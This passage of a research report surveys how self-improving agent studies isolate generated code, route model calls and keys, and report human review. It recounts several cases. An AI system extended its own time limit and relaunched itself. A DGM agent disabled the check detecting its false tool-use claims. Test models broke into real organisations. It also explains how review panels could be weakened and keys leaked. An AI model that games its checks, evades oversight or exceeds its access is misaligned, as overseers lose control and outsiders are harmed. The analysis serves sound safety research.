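Normally, the Infinity Machine won't use a verifier written by an agent until a person approves it. In autonomous mode, an agent chooses the problem and writes the verifier, and three machine checks replace the person:

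1. The controller runs the verifier on at least four cases with known outcomes, including invalid solutions that it must reject.
2. Another agent checks that the problem is still open and tries to fool the verifier. The controller replays every attempt.
3. After the search, an agent that has never seen the verifier writes its own and checks the best solution.

Only the first two checks happen before the controller approves the verifier. The third protects the final claim, but it comes too late to stop a search with a bad score.

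The second check proved useful in the first of three autonomous runs. The task was to build the largest code that can correct two deletions. The agent that set the task listed the record as 215 codewords, but the auditing agent found a public code with 223. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a known code and reported it as new.

All the checks missed an error in the second run, where the goal was a sorting network with as few comparators as possible. The agent entered the ends of the score range in the wrong order, so a network with $x$ comparators scored

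$$s(x) = \frac{x-175}{186-175}.$$

The record of 180 comparators scored about 0.45, while a better network with 179 would have scored only 0.36. The controller had checked whether the verifier counted comparators correctly, but not whether fewer comparators gave a higher score. No proposer found a network with 179, so the mistake didn't affect the result. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip design task and canceled that session before any proposer ran. One case doesn't prove that human approval is more reliable, but it shows that the machine checks didn't fully replace it.

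These checks mainly prevent false discoveries. The sandbox protects the host, and the controller runs the agent-written verifier there too. In both modes, people control publication because the agents cannot submit results anywhere.

### A proof checker as the judge

A scorer can be much harder to fool in mathematics, where proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to score agents that rewrite their own methods for finding proofs. The agents can edit their prompts, tools and workflow, and the procedure for making further edits. A fixed program outside the agents' workspace runs Lean, manages the benchmark and records the scores.

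That program combines the agent's proof with the original theorem and has Lean check the result, instead of relying on the agent's claim to have solved the problem. It rejects `sorry` and `admit`, which let Lean accept unfinished proofs, and top-level commands, which an agent could use to substitute a different theorem. Lean only has to determine whether the proof establishes the theorem, while a telescope referee depends on someone deciding what a plausible planet looks like.

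The proof check may still have a small gap. Some later agents often used `native_decide`, a Lean command that compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer. Such a proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as the small core that checks ordinary proofs, and the paper's list of rejected placeholders doesn't include the command. There is no sign that an agent used it to pass off a false proof.

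Li and colleagues give less detail on protecting the host. Each proof attempt runs in an "isolated" worker process on a copy of the workspace, with a limit of 1,200 seconds and a ban on starting other processes. They don't say whether the worker runs in a container or which files it can open. The fixed program also checks its own files for changes and reverts or rejects any it finds. This is a useful backup, but it suggests that the agents may have been able to change some of those files, which a read-only mount would have prevented.

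### Language models as reviewers

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps rewriting its own code while people use it, and language models review the changes. A supervisor outside the agent's code repository starts the agent and can stop it. The operator's `/panic` command reaches the supervisor before the agent processes it and ends all of the agent's processes. The spending limit is also outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools can't raise it.

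The owner chooses how much the agent may change. In "light" mode, it can't edit its own repository. In "advanced" mode, it can edit everything except the files that govern its behavior and review. In "pro" mode, it can propose changes to those too. Before a panel of language models reviews a change, a program computes a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes if the text does. After the review, the program computes the fingerprint again to check that nobody has altered the text. If too few reviewers respond, the change can't pass.

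The supervisor meets the privilege principle better than the review panel does, because the review logic is part of the repository that the agent can edit. In "pro" mode, the current reviewers judge any proposal to change the review process. If they approve a weaker version, every later change faces less scrutiny. The panel is better protected than SICA's overseer was, but less secure than a reviewer the agent can't edit.

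Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. If three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, only $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of harmful changes get past all three. If the reviewers share the same blind spots, up to 10% could.

The longest public test is of an agent called Hope, which had been in use for 161 days by August 6, 2026. About 3,600 people had talked to it through web chat, voice calls, email and other channels. They could report problems and suggest features, but Hope decided which changes to pursue. This largely reverses most proposals for human oversight, in which software suggests changes and people approve them. When people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, for example, it found the cause and added a safeguard. Public messages couldn't directly trigger a code change, a restart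 or a shell command.

Hope's repository received 1,085 changes to its own code in that time, or almost seven a day, and the agent wrote 94.2% of them. The team counted 1,522 reviewed attempts and a "recent" rejection rate of 63.5%. The panel evidently rejects many changes, but the figures don't measure how many harmful ones it let through. If all of the agent's roughly 1,022 changes came from the 1,522 attempts, the panel rejected at most a third of those attempts overall, well below the recent rate. Either the review became much stricter, or the two counts cover different changes.

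Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded case in which the agent resisted a shutdown. In earlier runs on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, however, the agent inherited the operator's home directory and could leave files on the real desktop. The team has since given GAIA runs separate folders, but concedes that complete file isolation needs "a stronger sandbox than path conventions alone".

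### What the boundary costs

A trusted controller takes more work to build than a loop that simply runs generated code. *Evolution Under Fire* needed a message protocol for model calls, a checker for submitted files and a restricted worker process. The limits can also cause errors. In the Infinity Machine, a fixed 2 GB memory limit stopped the evaluation of a valid solution, and Ganesan had to set limits separately for each task.

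The boundary also blocks some improvements. One of the Lean agents tried to add a searchable index of known results to help it break theorems into smaller parts, but the ban on starting processes prevented this. Its descendant dropped those tools and solved only 13.2% of its benchmark, whereas the initial agent had solved about 37% of the original set. The ban may have made little difference, since later attempts to break theorems into parts failed for other reasons. In the single run that Li and colleagues report, the best agent solved 45.1% of the held-out problems, up from 12.7% for the initial one. A system with a workflow designed by people solved 99.2%, though with a different language model.

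The drawback of placing limits outside the agent's reach is easier to see in the Infinity Machine. Its controller held a list of strategies to suggest to proposers, such as simplifying a solution or rewriting it from scratch. The agent couldn't edit this list, and some strategies led proposers to return record solutions unchanged. Ganesan wrote new strategies for mathematics by hand, and the next session on one open problem in quantum computing improved the best known bound from 12 to 10. Ganesan now wants the agent to propose strategies itself, subject to the same tests as other edits. This seems reasonable, because editing the list wouldn't give the agent new access to the host or to its own grade.

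A search with narrow limits can still improve an agent substantially. In *Evolution Under Fire*, the search could change only the candidate's scaffold, yet it reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark from 50.4% to 3.0%. The selected agent also solved 28 of 60 ordinary tasks, one more than the initial agent.

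## Could the generated agents reach the internet?

A trusted controller can keep the scores and the spending limit out of an agent's reach. It can't cut the agent off from the network completely, because the agent has to call its language model, which in most of these studies ran on a company's servers. Each call needs an outside connection and an access key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. A claim that agents had no network access is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how their model calls reached those servers.

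A scaffold written by people can run outside the sandbox, call the model from there and send only shell commands inside, as AISI's Inspect software does. The sandbox can then stay offline. In a self-improving agent, however, the scaffold is the untrusted code, so it belongs inside the sandbox and its model calls start there too.

### Four ways to connect an agent to its model

The simplest arrangement gives the container ordinary internet access and puts the key inside it. Any program in the container can then contact any public address and read the key. A stolen key works from any computer until its owner cancels it, and it often gives access to every model on the account. The bill could be large. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) search cost an estimated $22,000 over about two weeks, so the accounts behind it had to allow spending of roughly

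$$\frac{\$22{,}000}{14 \text{ days}} \approx \$1{,}600 \text{ per day.}$$

Someone who stole the keys could have spent at least that much.

An allow list limits connections to a few addresses. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime software provides one. On Linux, it gives commands their own view of the network, as a container does, and sends their traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that passes requests only to domains the user has configured. Connections that bypass the proxy fail. If the list contains only its model provider's domain, an agent could reach nothing else. But the list by itself doesn't hide the key, and an agent can still send private data to the provider by copying a file into a prompt.

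A broker keeps the key outside the sandbox, and code can't leak a key it never receives. In Docker's agent sandboxes, a proxy adds the key to each request after the request leaves the agent's environment. Docker, which is advertising its own product, says the proxy adds an Anthropic key only to requests bound for Anthropic's own address, so an agent can't have the key sent to a different server. The controller in *Evolution Under Fire* works similarly and also limits the number of calls.

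A broker still lets the agent spend money and send data to the provider. Some providers also offer web search that runs on their own servers. If the broker forwards every request unchanged, an agent could turn on this search and read the web from a sandbox with no internet connection. A safer broker would accept only the message text and a few harmless settings, and write the rest of the request itself.

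Running the model locally removes the need for a company's API key. Docker's Model Runner, for example, serves a model on the user's computer and doesn't require one. The sandbox still needs a connection to the host, and the operator has to make sure it leads only to the model. Researchers are also limited to models whose weights they can download and to the hardware they have. Liu and colleagues report their search times for the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which few individuals own.

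### What the teams wrote

| System | Statement on the network | Route to the model | Location of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | No mention | Candidate calls OpenAI itself | Environment variable |
| SICA | No mention | Probably direct from the container | Inside the container |
| DGM | "Limited network access" | Provider's interface, route unclear | Host's shell, perhaps also the sandbox |
| HGM | No mention | Unclear | Unclear |
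| Hyperagents | No general access to outside networks | Container shares the host's network | File in a folder the container can see |
| MGM | "No network access" | Unclear, probably a local model | Possibly none needed |
| *Evolution Under Fire* | Candidate needs no connection of its own | Controller | Outside the candidate's process |
| Infinity Machine | Off by default, on in two phases | Must start outside the sandbox | Never in the sandbox |

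The entries for keys in ADAS and SICA come from the teams' setup instructions. The entries for the model route and key in Hyperagents come from documentation of its code.

The ADAS paper says that all generated code ran in containers, but a container with default settings can usually connect to the whole internet. The code may have had anything from open access to access limited by a strict allow list. Gödel Agent's prompt lets the agent install external libraries, which normally means downloading them, so the agent probably had internet access.

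The DGM wording is a little more informative. Zhang and colleagues state in their ethics statement that agents had "limited network access" and that they used the models through the providers' interfaces, so at least one route out existed. "Limited" could mean an allow list of only the providers' addresses, or a container that blocks incoming connections but can contact any website. The measure counts as "asserted" because the wording doesn't distinguish between these.

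Whether the agents had open internet access matters for the scores as well as for safety. The accepted fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public, so an agent with open access could look up an answer instead of working it out. The team's evidence against memorization doesn't rule this out, because an agent that had learned to search for published fixes might do well on several benchmarks.

### Keys and connections in the code

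According to DGM's README, users store their OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the host's shell settings, where the controller can use them directly. The coding agent calls Claude from inside the sandbox, so it needs either a copy of the Anthropic key or a broker. The README doesn't mention a broker, which makes a copy more likely, but only the source code could show which one it uses.

Zhang and colleagues also promise in the ethics statement to remove keys from the logs they release. This sensible precaution would matter most if an agent could print its own key. However, the promise is only weak evidence that the agents had keys, since keys can also end up in the controller's logs.

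Mintlify hosts documentation of the Hyperagents code, though it is unclear whether the research team wrote it. According to this documentation, every container runs with `network_mode="host"` so that the agent inside can reach its model. According to Docker's *Host network driver*, such a container shares the host's network connections instead of getting isolated ones. The agent can contact whatever the host can contact, including services that the host offers only to itself, such as a database without a password. A web server that the agent starts on port 80 is also available on port 80 of the host.

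Security checklists advise against this setting. Datadog's *The host's network namespace should be hidden from containers* cites control 5.9 of the CIS Docker benchmark, a common standard for configuring containers.

The setting seems to contradict the claim in Hyperagents that the agents had no general access to outside networks, but both could be true if the team's machines sat behind a firewall or a company proxy, because the containers would have inherited those restrictions. The documentation offers slight support for this, since its container build instructions mention environments that rely on a forwarded proxy. Even if the team's machines were restricted this way, the claim wouldn't hold for someone who runs the same code on a laptop with an ordinary connection.

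The keys have little protection. Mintlify has users save them in a `.env` file in the repository's main folder, and the container mounts that whole folder with read and write access. An agent with a shell could presumably open the file. The program resets the repository to its original state after each generation, which restores changed code but can't retrieve a key that has already left the machine.

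The same documentation lists the DGM coding agent among the programs that can run in these containers. Hyperagents used DGM for comparison, so those runs probably had the same network setting. The original DGM experiments may have used a different one.

The documentation also shows why a claim about network access has to specify whether it covers building the container or running it. Building the container requires a connection because the installer downloads packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software. If a team built the container online and then ran it offline, "no network access" would still be a fair description of the experiment.

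### No access, or none by default

Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim, reporting that MGM's containers had no network access at all, but they don't explain how the agents reached their model. The search used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which the team probably ran on its own processors, so calls to the model didn't have to leave the building, though they still had to leave the container.

Programs on one machine can exchange messages through a special file, even in a container without a network. If MGM used this method, the claim is literally true. The team may instead have connected the containers to the model over an internal network and meant only that the containers couldn't reach the internet. Either arrangement protects outsiders, but an internal network may include other people's machines. This could be a real concern if the experiments ran on a shared cluster, and Liu and colleagues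 thank two computing centers for their resources.

In the transfer tests, the team ran finished scaffolds on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the ethics statement makes no exception for these runs. If the team used DeepSeek's hosted service, something had to connect to the internet. That would be consistent with the statement if a broker outside the containers made the connection.

Ganesan reports that the Infinity Machine's sandboxes have no network access by default and never contain credentials. The agents that search for solutions use Claude Sonnet 5.5, a hosted model, so their model calls must be made from outside the sandbox. This is consistent with the controller checking the budget before every call.

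The default has two exceptions, both in autonomous mode. The scout, which selects a research problem and writes the program that scores solutions, has internet access, as does the auditor, which checks the scout's work. Both used it. In the first run, the auditor needed it to catch the outdated record. In the third, two sites for scientific papers throttled the agents' requests. The later check of the final solution runs offline.

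Ganesan explains that the access is for reading catalogs and the literature, but the safety section doesn't list the permitted sites. The scout reads pages written by strangers before it writes the scoring program, and one of those pages could contain instructions aimed at language models. Ganesan also states that agents cannot publish anything. The sandbox ensures this in the offline phases, but it is harder to guarantee for an agent on the open web, which doesn't need the operator's credentials to post on a site that accepts anonymous comments. A proxy that permits only reading from a list of catalogs would better support this statement.

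### Test environments that were online by mistake

In 2026, several companies learned that test environments they had believed to be offline were connected to the internet. The tests were security evaluations, not agent design searches, and the models had been instructed to attack simulated targets. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) and related posts by the same software developer quote the companies' own statements. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. The incidents involved six runs. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners had it removed about an hour later. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it was in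 a simulation without internet access. The company attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner.

Irregular, a security testing company, hosted the misconfigured environment in some of those tests, as Willison notes, and it also ran tests for OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI reported in early August that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given models access to the public internet during tests meant to be isolated. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. On August 5, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that an error by Irregular had also given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. AISI also reported unsanctioned actions by agents in late July, but it had given those agents internet access on purpose.

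An agent design search doesn't ask its agents to break into anything, so the same mistake would be less likely to end in an intrusion, but the mistake could happen in any study. The companies had more staff and money for security than most research teams, and some of the errors still went unnoticed for months. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate for connected environments could be higher, because the total also includes runs that may have been offline as intended.

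The Anthropic case also shows that assurances in prompts are weak evidence, including the one that Nöther and colleagues gave the adversary in MaMa.

### What would make "no network" checkable

To make a claim about internet access checkable, a paper would need to specify which code the claim covers. Candidate agents, the meta agent and the small programs that candidates write can all run in different places, and one of them may be online while the others aren't. The paper would also need to distinguish access while the container is being built from access while it is running.

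The team would then publish the exact command or configuration file used to start the container in the experiments. The name of a setting isn't enough. For example, *docker backend*, the documentation of a small project for running coding agents in containers, warns that its "isolated" network policy blocks domain name lookups but still lets code connect to a server if it already has the numeric address.

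The route to the model needs an equally precise description, covering where the model ran, which program held the key, and which requests that program would forward. For DGM, this description would replace the word "limited" with a list of addresses. For MGM, it would take about one sentence.

Even a correct configuration file doesn't prove that the experiment was offline, because the machine around the container may differ from what the researchers expect. The controller should therefore also test the connection from inside each sandbox before the agent starts. The test should try to reach one public site by name, another by numeric address, and the host's own services, and every attempt should fail. The same test should succeed from a machine known to be online, since otherwise a failure might only mean that the site was down. If anything except the model responds to a request from inside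 the sandbox, the controller should stop the run.

Such a test is cheap. If it took one second for each of the roughly 2,850 task runs in DGM's first two testing stages, it would add

$$2{,}850 \text{ s} \approx 48 \text{ minutes}$$

of computing to a search that lasted two weeks. Testing only once would be cheaper still, but it would miss an error that affects some environments and not others.

The last piece of evidence is a record of every connection the sandboxes attempted, including refused ones. The host or the broker has to keep this record, since a hyperagent can edit its own logging. None of the teams' safety and ethics statements mentions one. Ganesan saves the files and events of each autonomous run, which would be a good place for such a record, but has not yet published the session folders for the three runs in which agents had internet access.

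## How consistently are the measures reported?

The missing connection records fit a wider pattern. The table below grades eleven studies on five measures, using the same four grades as before: *described* (in use, with details), *asserted* (in use, without details), *recommended* (only advised to others) and *silent* (here, not mentioned in the main text or in any safety or ethics statement). Details in an appendix or README can raise a grade.

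| Study | Isolation | Network | Resource caps | Human review | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | Silent | Silent | Described | Asserted | – |
| ADAS (2024) | Asserted | Silent | Silent | Asserted | Described |
| Gödel Agent (2024) | Recommended | Silent | Described | Silent | Described |
| SICA (2025) | Recommended | Silent | Described | Asserted | Described |
| DGM (2025) | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Described |
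| El and colleagues (2025) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Described |
| HGM (2026) | Asserted | Silent | Described | Asserted | – |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Described | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Described |
| MaMa (2026) | Silent | Silent | Described | Described | – |
| MGM (2026) | Described | Described | Silent | Silent | Described |
| Infinity Machine (2026) | Described | Described | Described | Described | – |

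Human review means that a person read code, changes or logs. A resource cap has to limit a running program or agent, so the 25 iterations of the ADAS search don't count. A dash means no grade was given, because warnings usually appear in a code repository and their absence from a paper proves little.

| Measure | Described | Asserted | Recommended | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
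| Network | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Resource caps | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Human review | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Warnings | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts come from a hand-picked sample in which several studies share authors or code, so they are not rates for the whole field. The sample includes only one system built around a trusted controller, the Infinity Machine. It leaves out others, such as *Evolution Under Fire*, that would have raised the count for described isolation. Some grades are also borderline. If the word "containers" were enough detail for ADAS, four studies would count as describing their isolation instead of three.

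### Why timeouts get more detail than sandboxes

Six teams report that they isolated their agents, but only four of them name containers, and only three give some indication of which files the agents could reach. Ganesan alone gives a memory limit, and only because the limit stopped a valid solution.

Authors describe resource caps more often than any other measure except warnings. This is probably because caps affect scores and costs, so they belong in an account of the method even if the authors never think about safety. SICA's timeout is part of the formula that ranks its agents. The HGM team raised its time limit because the old one might have eliminated strong agents. Ganesan introduced a spending cap after one expensive run. A read-only mount, by contrast, seldom changes a benchmark score, so an author can leave it out without making the results harder to follow.

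One group of researchers has improved its reporting on isolation, from unspecified containers in ADAS to Docker containers with a restricted workspace in Hyperagents. The whole sample shows no steady trend, since two of the five studies from 2026 don't describe their isolation. Good reporting doesn't require a large team, as the fullest account comes from Ganesan, who built the Infinity Machine for a single operator with a laptop and a cloud account.

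### Where the details are

A reader who checks only one part of a publication can easily miss a containment measure. SICA's README mentions its container, but the paper does not. The MGM paper describes its containers in the ethical considerations at the end, and STOP reports its timeout in an appendix.

DGM's details are the most scattered. In the DGM abstract, Zhang and colleagues give sandboxing and human oversight as examples of their precautions, and the Hyperagents abstract gives the same two examples. The evidence for these measures is less even than the abstracts suggest. The Hyperagents team describes its containers, but both papers offer little evidence of human oversight.

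The most specific information about DGM's network access is in an appendix, in the description of the agent's command-line tool. According to the description, the tool provides no internet access, but the agent can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror, a server that keeps copies of them. If this is accurate, "limited network access" included package downloads as well as model calls. But the description is an instruction to a model and may not be accurate, as with Anthropic's prompts that described Claude as offline when it wasn't. It is also part of the tool code that DGM's agents could rewrite, so later agents may have received different text. The ethics statement would have been a better place for this information.

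### Who looked, and could they stop the run?

Eight of the eleven teams mention human review, and eight report resource caps. Six of the eight that mention review give hardly any details, so "human oversight" could mean that someone watched the search continuously or that someone skimmed the changes a week later.

Few teams identify the reviewers. The others usually write "we" or use a general term such as "manual inspection". In the Infinity Machine, the reviewer was Ganesan, who also wrote the scoring programs for the main problems, started the sessions and rechecked every published result outside the sandboxes. This makes responsibility clear, but it also means one person was checking their own setup.

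The papers also often leave unclear what reviewers were looking for. MaMa specifies that people rated 50 runs, but they did so to test the automatic scores. The HGM team read code changes mainly out of scientific interest. The only inspection DGM describes in any detail was a search for memorized solutions. These are all good reasons to read a log, but someone looking for memorized solutions could easily overlook a careless `rm` command, which deletes files.

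The timing of a review determines whether it can prevent harm. The published algorithms for ADAS, DGM and Hyperagents have no step in which a person approves code before it runs, so unless they omit a step, people must have read the code during or after the run. STOP's test of the sandbox setting is an exception because the researchers searched the generated programs without running them, but it was a separate experiment, not a check on the main search.

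Only Ganesan documents a person stopping runs, which happened three times. One was the chip design session with the reversed score. Another was a later chip session in which the first designs already earned the maximum score, so better designs could not score higher. Ganesan also canceled two autonomous jobs that had started in the same second and were sharing a folder. All three interventions were responses to setup mistakes, not harmful acts by an agent, but they show that the operator was paying attention and could stop a session.

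Reading the logs also revealed errors that the automatic checks had missed. For example, the program that evaluated chip designs counted layout errors after the first attempt to route the wires instead of the last. Ganesan concludes that such mistakes would have put wrong numbers in the paper if a person had not read the logs. Ganesan was less involved in the three autonomous runs, where the operator only wrote the goal and started the job.

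The DGM team could presumably also have stopped its search at any time, since anyone who starts a program can normally end it. But stopping it would have protected the host only if someone noticed a problem in time, and Zhang and colleagues don't say who was watching during the two weeks.

### Reading 80 changes or 2,850 logs

DGM's search on SWE-bench produced 80 code changes. One change printed in the paper lets an agent replace a piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and adds a 65-line test file. Suppose an experienced programmer needs 15 minutes for a change of this size. Reading all of them would take

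$$80 \times 15 \text{ min} = 20 \text{ hours.}$$

The logs are a much bigger job. The first two testing stages alone came to roughly 2,850 task runs. At 10 minutes per log, reading them would take

$$2{,}850 \times 10 \text{ min} = 475 \text{ hours,}$$

or about 12 working weeks, and this leaves out the larger tests for the best agents. The reading times are guesses, but even if they were off by a factor of two, reading the changes would be feasible for one person and reading all the logs would not.

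One person could even have approved every change before the new agent ran. The main cost would have been delay. The search handled two changes at a time, so there were about 40 pairs. If a pair was ready at a random time of day and the reviewer worked eight hours a day, a third of the pairs would need no waiting, and the rest would wait an average of eight hours. This adds

$$40 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 8 \text{ h} \approx 213 \text{ hours,}$$

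or about nine days, to a two-week search, not counting weekends. A second reviewer in a distant time zone would shorten the delay considerably. Nine days is a lot for a team with a deadline, but it is a price that a team could choose to pay.

Reading the changes would not replace reading the logs. A change shows what the new agent will be able to do, but not which commands the parent ran while writing it or what the new agent did in its tests. A tool that cleans up temporary files can look harmless in the code and still delete the wrong folder when an agent gives it the wrong path.

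A sensible compromise would be to read every change before testing, search all the logs automatically for risky commands, and read a random sample of 100 logs. By the same estimates, the reading would take about 37 hours, which is modest for a search that cost $22,000. The automatic search would cover every run but miss some cases, as STOP's text search probably did.

The time needed to read every change grows with the size of the study. At 15 minutes per change, MGM's 24 changes per search would take six hours. The Hyperagents team ran its main system on paper review and robotics five times, for 100 iterations each. If each iteration produced one change, reading all 500 would take about 125 hours, not counting the comparison systems and later experiments. The team says humans oversaw all of its experiments but doesn't report how many changes they read.

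### What conferences ask for

The conferences where these studies appear have rules about ethics and reproducibility, but they don't focus on containment. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has a code of ethics and encourages but doesn't require authors to include statements on ethics and reproducibility.

Zhang and colleagues wrote both an ethics statement and a safety discussion for DGM. The ethics statement affirms the ICLR code and covers human subjects, misuse, software licenses, bias and conflicts of interest. Only one sentence covers the sandbox, the resource limits and the network, but it reports more than the safety discussion, which doesn't mention the network. The invitation to write a separate statement may have led them to report more.

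The reproducibility statement directs readers to the algorithm, model settings, benchmark tasks, code changes and costs. It doesn't list the sandbox configuration, though that may be among the "environment specifications" promised for release with the code.

The paper also promises that the release will have "default sandboxing" and exclude anything that gives the software elevated access to a computer. The README seems to conflict with the promise about access, because it tells some users to join the `docker` group, which grants root-level privileges. A conference reviewer who saw only the paper couldn't have known about that instruction.

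NeurIPS, another large conference, has authors fill in a checklist. The 2025 version includes a question about the hardware, memory and running time needed to reproduce the experiments. Its question about safeguards concerns the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Neither question covers what generated code could access during the experiment. The MaMa team's list of processors, memory and graphics cards is the kind of answer the hardware question calls for, and it includes nothing about isolation.

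Some research comes closer to a standard. In their overview of self-modifying scaffolds, Wei and colleagues recommend isolating the systems and granting them as few permissions as possible, each for a limited time. They want researchers to judge defenses by how often attacks succeed, how long isolation takes and how much the defense slows down legitimate work. These numbers would be more useful than the word "sandboxed". But the recommendations are for people who build and test such systems, and authors don't have to follow them to publish a paper. *Inside the Scaffold* surveyed isolation in coding agents by reading source code rather than by checking what the developers disclosed.

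### Is a short statement enough?

Authors have reasonable grounds for describing containment briefly. Papers have page limits, and most readers want to know how the search works. Many coding studies use SWE-bench, whose evaluation software can run tests in Docker containers, so authors may assume that their colleagues know the setup. If the agents only solve puzzles or fix bugs, a page about their confinement can seem out of proportion to the risk. Authors who publish their code may also think that interested readers can find the settings there.

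Lack of space is the weakest of these arguments, because appendices can be long and the type of sandbox and its time limit would fit on one line. The DGM paper runs to more than 70 pages with its appendices, which list all 200 SWE-bench tasks by name.

A paper can leave a standard container undescribed when it runs only the code under test, but not when it runs the agent that writes the code. For the agent, each team has to extend the standard setup with a connection to the agent's model and with write access, and readers can't guess the details of these additions.

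Public code helps show which containment measures a study used, but it may have changed since the experiments. Much of the containment also depends on how the machine running the code was set up, as the conflicting accounts of network access in Hyperagents show.

The best argument for describing the measures briefly is that the risk is low, which is probably true of a small puzzle search with GPT-4. But without the details, readers have to take that judgment on trust. The details also matter to readers who aren't interested in safety, because network access and time limits can affect which agents score well. A team that repeats the search with different settings may get different agents and not know why.

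Ganesan's paper accounts for all 104 recorded runs on the main problems. Five reached the spending cap, four stopped because of a spending limit at the cloud provider, and one ran out of steps. Another three runs were lost before scoring and are missing from the records. From these few extra numbers, readers can tell that the limits were working and how complete the records are.

### What a complete report would contain

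All of the following would fit on about one page of an appendix:

- **Code covered:** whether each measure applied to the meta agent, the candidate agents, the small programs they wrote, or all of these.
- **Sandbox:** the software and version, the exact launch settings, and every host folder that the code could read or change.
- **Network:** the permitted destinations, the route to the language model and the location of the access keys.
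- **Limits:** the figures for time, memory, storage, processes and money, the program that enforced them, and how often a run reached each one.
- **Editable files:** what the agents could change, and what protected the rest.
- **Human review:** who read how many changes and logs, what they were looking for, whether they read them before or after the code ran, and whether they could stop the search.
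- **Incidents and gaps:** unexpected actions, canceled sessions, and runs or agents missing from the published records.
- **Models:** the exact versions, and which changes of model or task would require a new safety assessment.

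## Do the measures match the risks the authors describe?

Several teams name risks that their containment measures should reduce. The measures correspond to those risks roughly as follows.

| Risk | Measure offered | System |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive code | Containers and other sandboxes | ADAS, DGM, Hyperagents |
| Runaway execution | Time limits | DGM |
| Misaligned behavior that grows over generations | Monitoring of scores and code changes | DGM |
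| Code too complex to understand | An archive that traces each agent's ancestry | DGM |
| Careless use or misuse after release | Warnings and advice | ADAS, DGM, Hyperagents |

In their safety discussion of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), Zhang and colleagues list risks in one paragraph and safeguards in the next, without matching them to each other. The listed risks are that agents might develop security holes, misaligned behavior or code that nobody understands. The two firmest safeguards, the sandbox and the time limit, instead reduce the risk of unintended actions on the host and of exhausted resources, which the list leaves out. Protection against the listed risks depends mostly on people reading scores, code changes and the archive.

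### Runaway programs

The measures in the first two pairs fit their risks well, and there is evidence of what can happen without them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presents a system that automates machine learning research. A language model proposes an idea, edits the code of an experiment, runs it and writes a paper about the results. Like an agent search, the system repeatedly runs model-written code, though it doesn't design agents.

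Its developers admit that it had "minimal direct sandboxing" and describe what followed. In one run, the experiment code relaunched itself, and the number of Python processes grew until a person had to intervene. In another, the code saved a copy of its progress after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. It also imported unfamiliar Python libraries.

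A container with default settings would have stopped none of the first three problems, because it has no limit on how much of the host's processing power and disk space it can use. Preventing the first problem requires a cap on processes, the second a cap on storage, and the third a timer that the experiment code can't edit. The developers recommend containers, storage limits and restricted internet access, with an exception for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. This report therefore grades the system's isolation as "recommended".

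*The AI Scientist* covered 616 ideas in its main experiments but does not report how many runs went wrong, so readers cannot calculate an accident rate.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behavior, includes a later account by the developers. In this version, the code ran in a "controlled sandbox", and the system changed a two-hour limit to four hours. Neither account makes clear whether the edit gave the system more time. The two descriptions of the sandbox could both be true, but a reader who saw only the later one would expect much stronger isolation. The developers add that such attempts are easy to spot and patch "at current agent capabilities", which may be true, but spotting a runaway program doesn't free the disk space it has already filled.

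One advantage of the loose setup was that the agent could fix a mistake the developers had made. They had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one type of experiment, and in every successful run the agent noticed the error and fixed it. But a sandbox with a writable workspace would have allowed the same fix.

Later research systems put much of the advice into practice. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes running each experiment in a new Docker container with 8 GB of memory, a default time limit of five to ten minutes and no network access while the experiment runs. Before the run, a program parses the code and rejects certain commands, including `os.system`, which the earlier system had used to relaunch its own script. The paper lists no disk space limit, so an experiment could still save far too many files before its time ran out.

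*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that conducts studies with human participants. The coding agent sets the time limit for its own code, up to a fixed ceiling. This removes most of the incentive to tamper with the limit, because an agent with a slow analysis can choose a longer limit. The system also monitors storage and enforces a hard limit on it.

### What monitoring and archives can catch

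Monitoring is a much weaker match for misaligned behavior that grows over generations. Suppose one DGM agent solves 40% of its tasks, and a modified copy solves 45% because it takes an unsafe shortcut. If both have the same number of children, the first factor in DGM's selection rule determines which is likelier to become a parent:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.40-0.5)}} \approx 0.27, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.45-0.5)}} \approx 0.38.$$

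The controller would choose the agent with the shortcut about 40% more often. A person who monitors only the scores would see progress. Someone who reads the code changes might recognize the shortcut but would then have to remove the agent by hand.

Zhang and colleagues encountered a related problem when they tried to use DGM to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which an agent falsely claims to have used a tool. One agent disabled the check that detected these claims. Isolation could not have prevented this, because the agent only changed code that the experiment let it edit.

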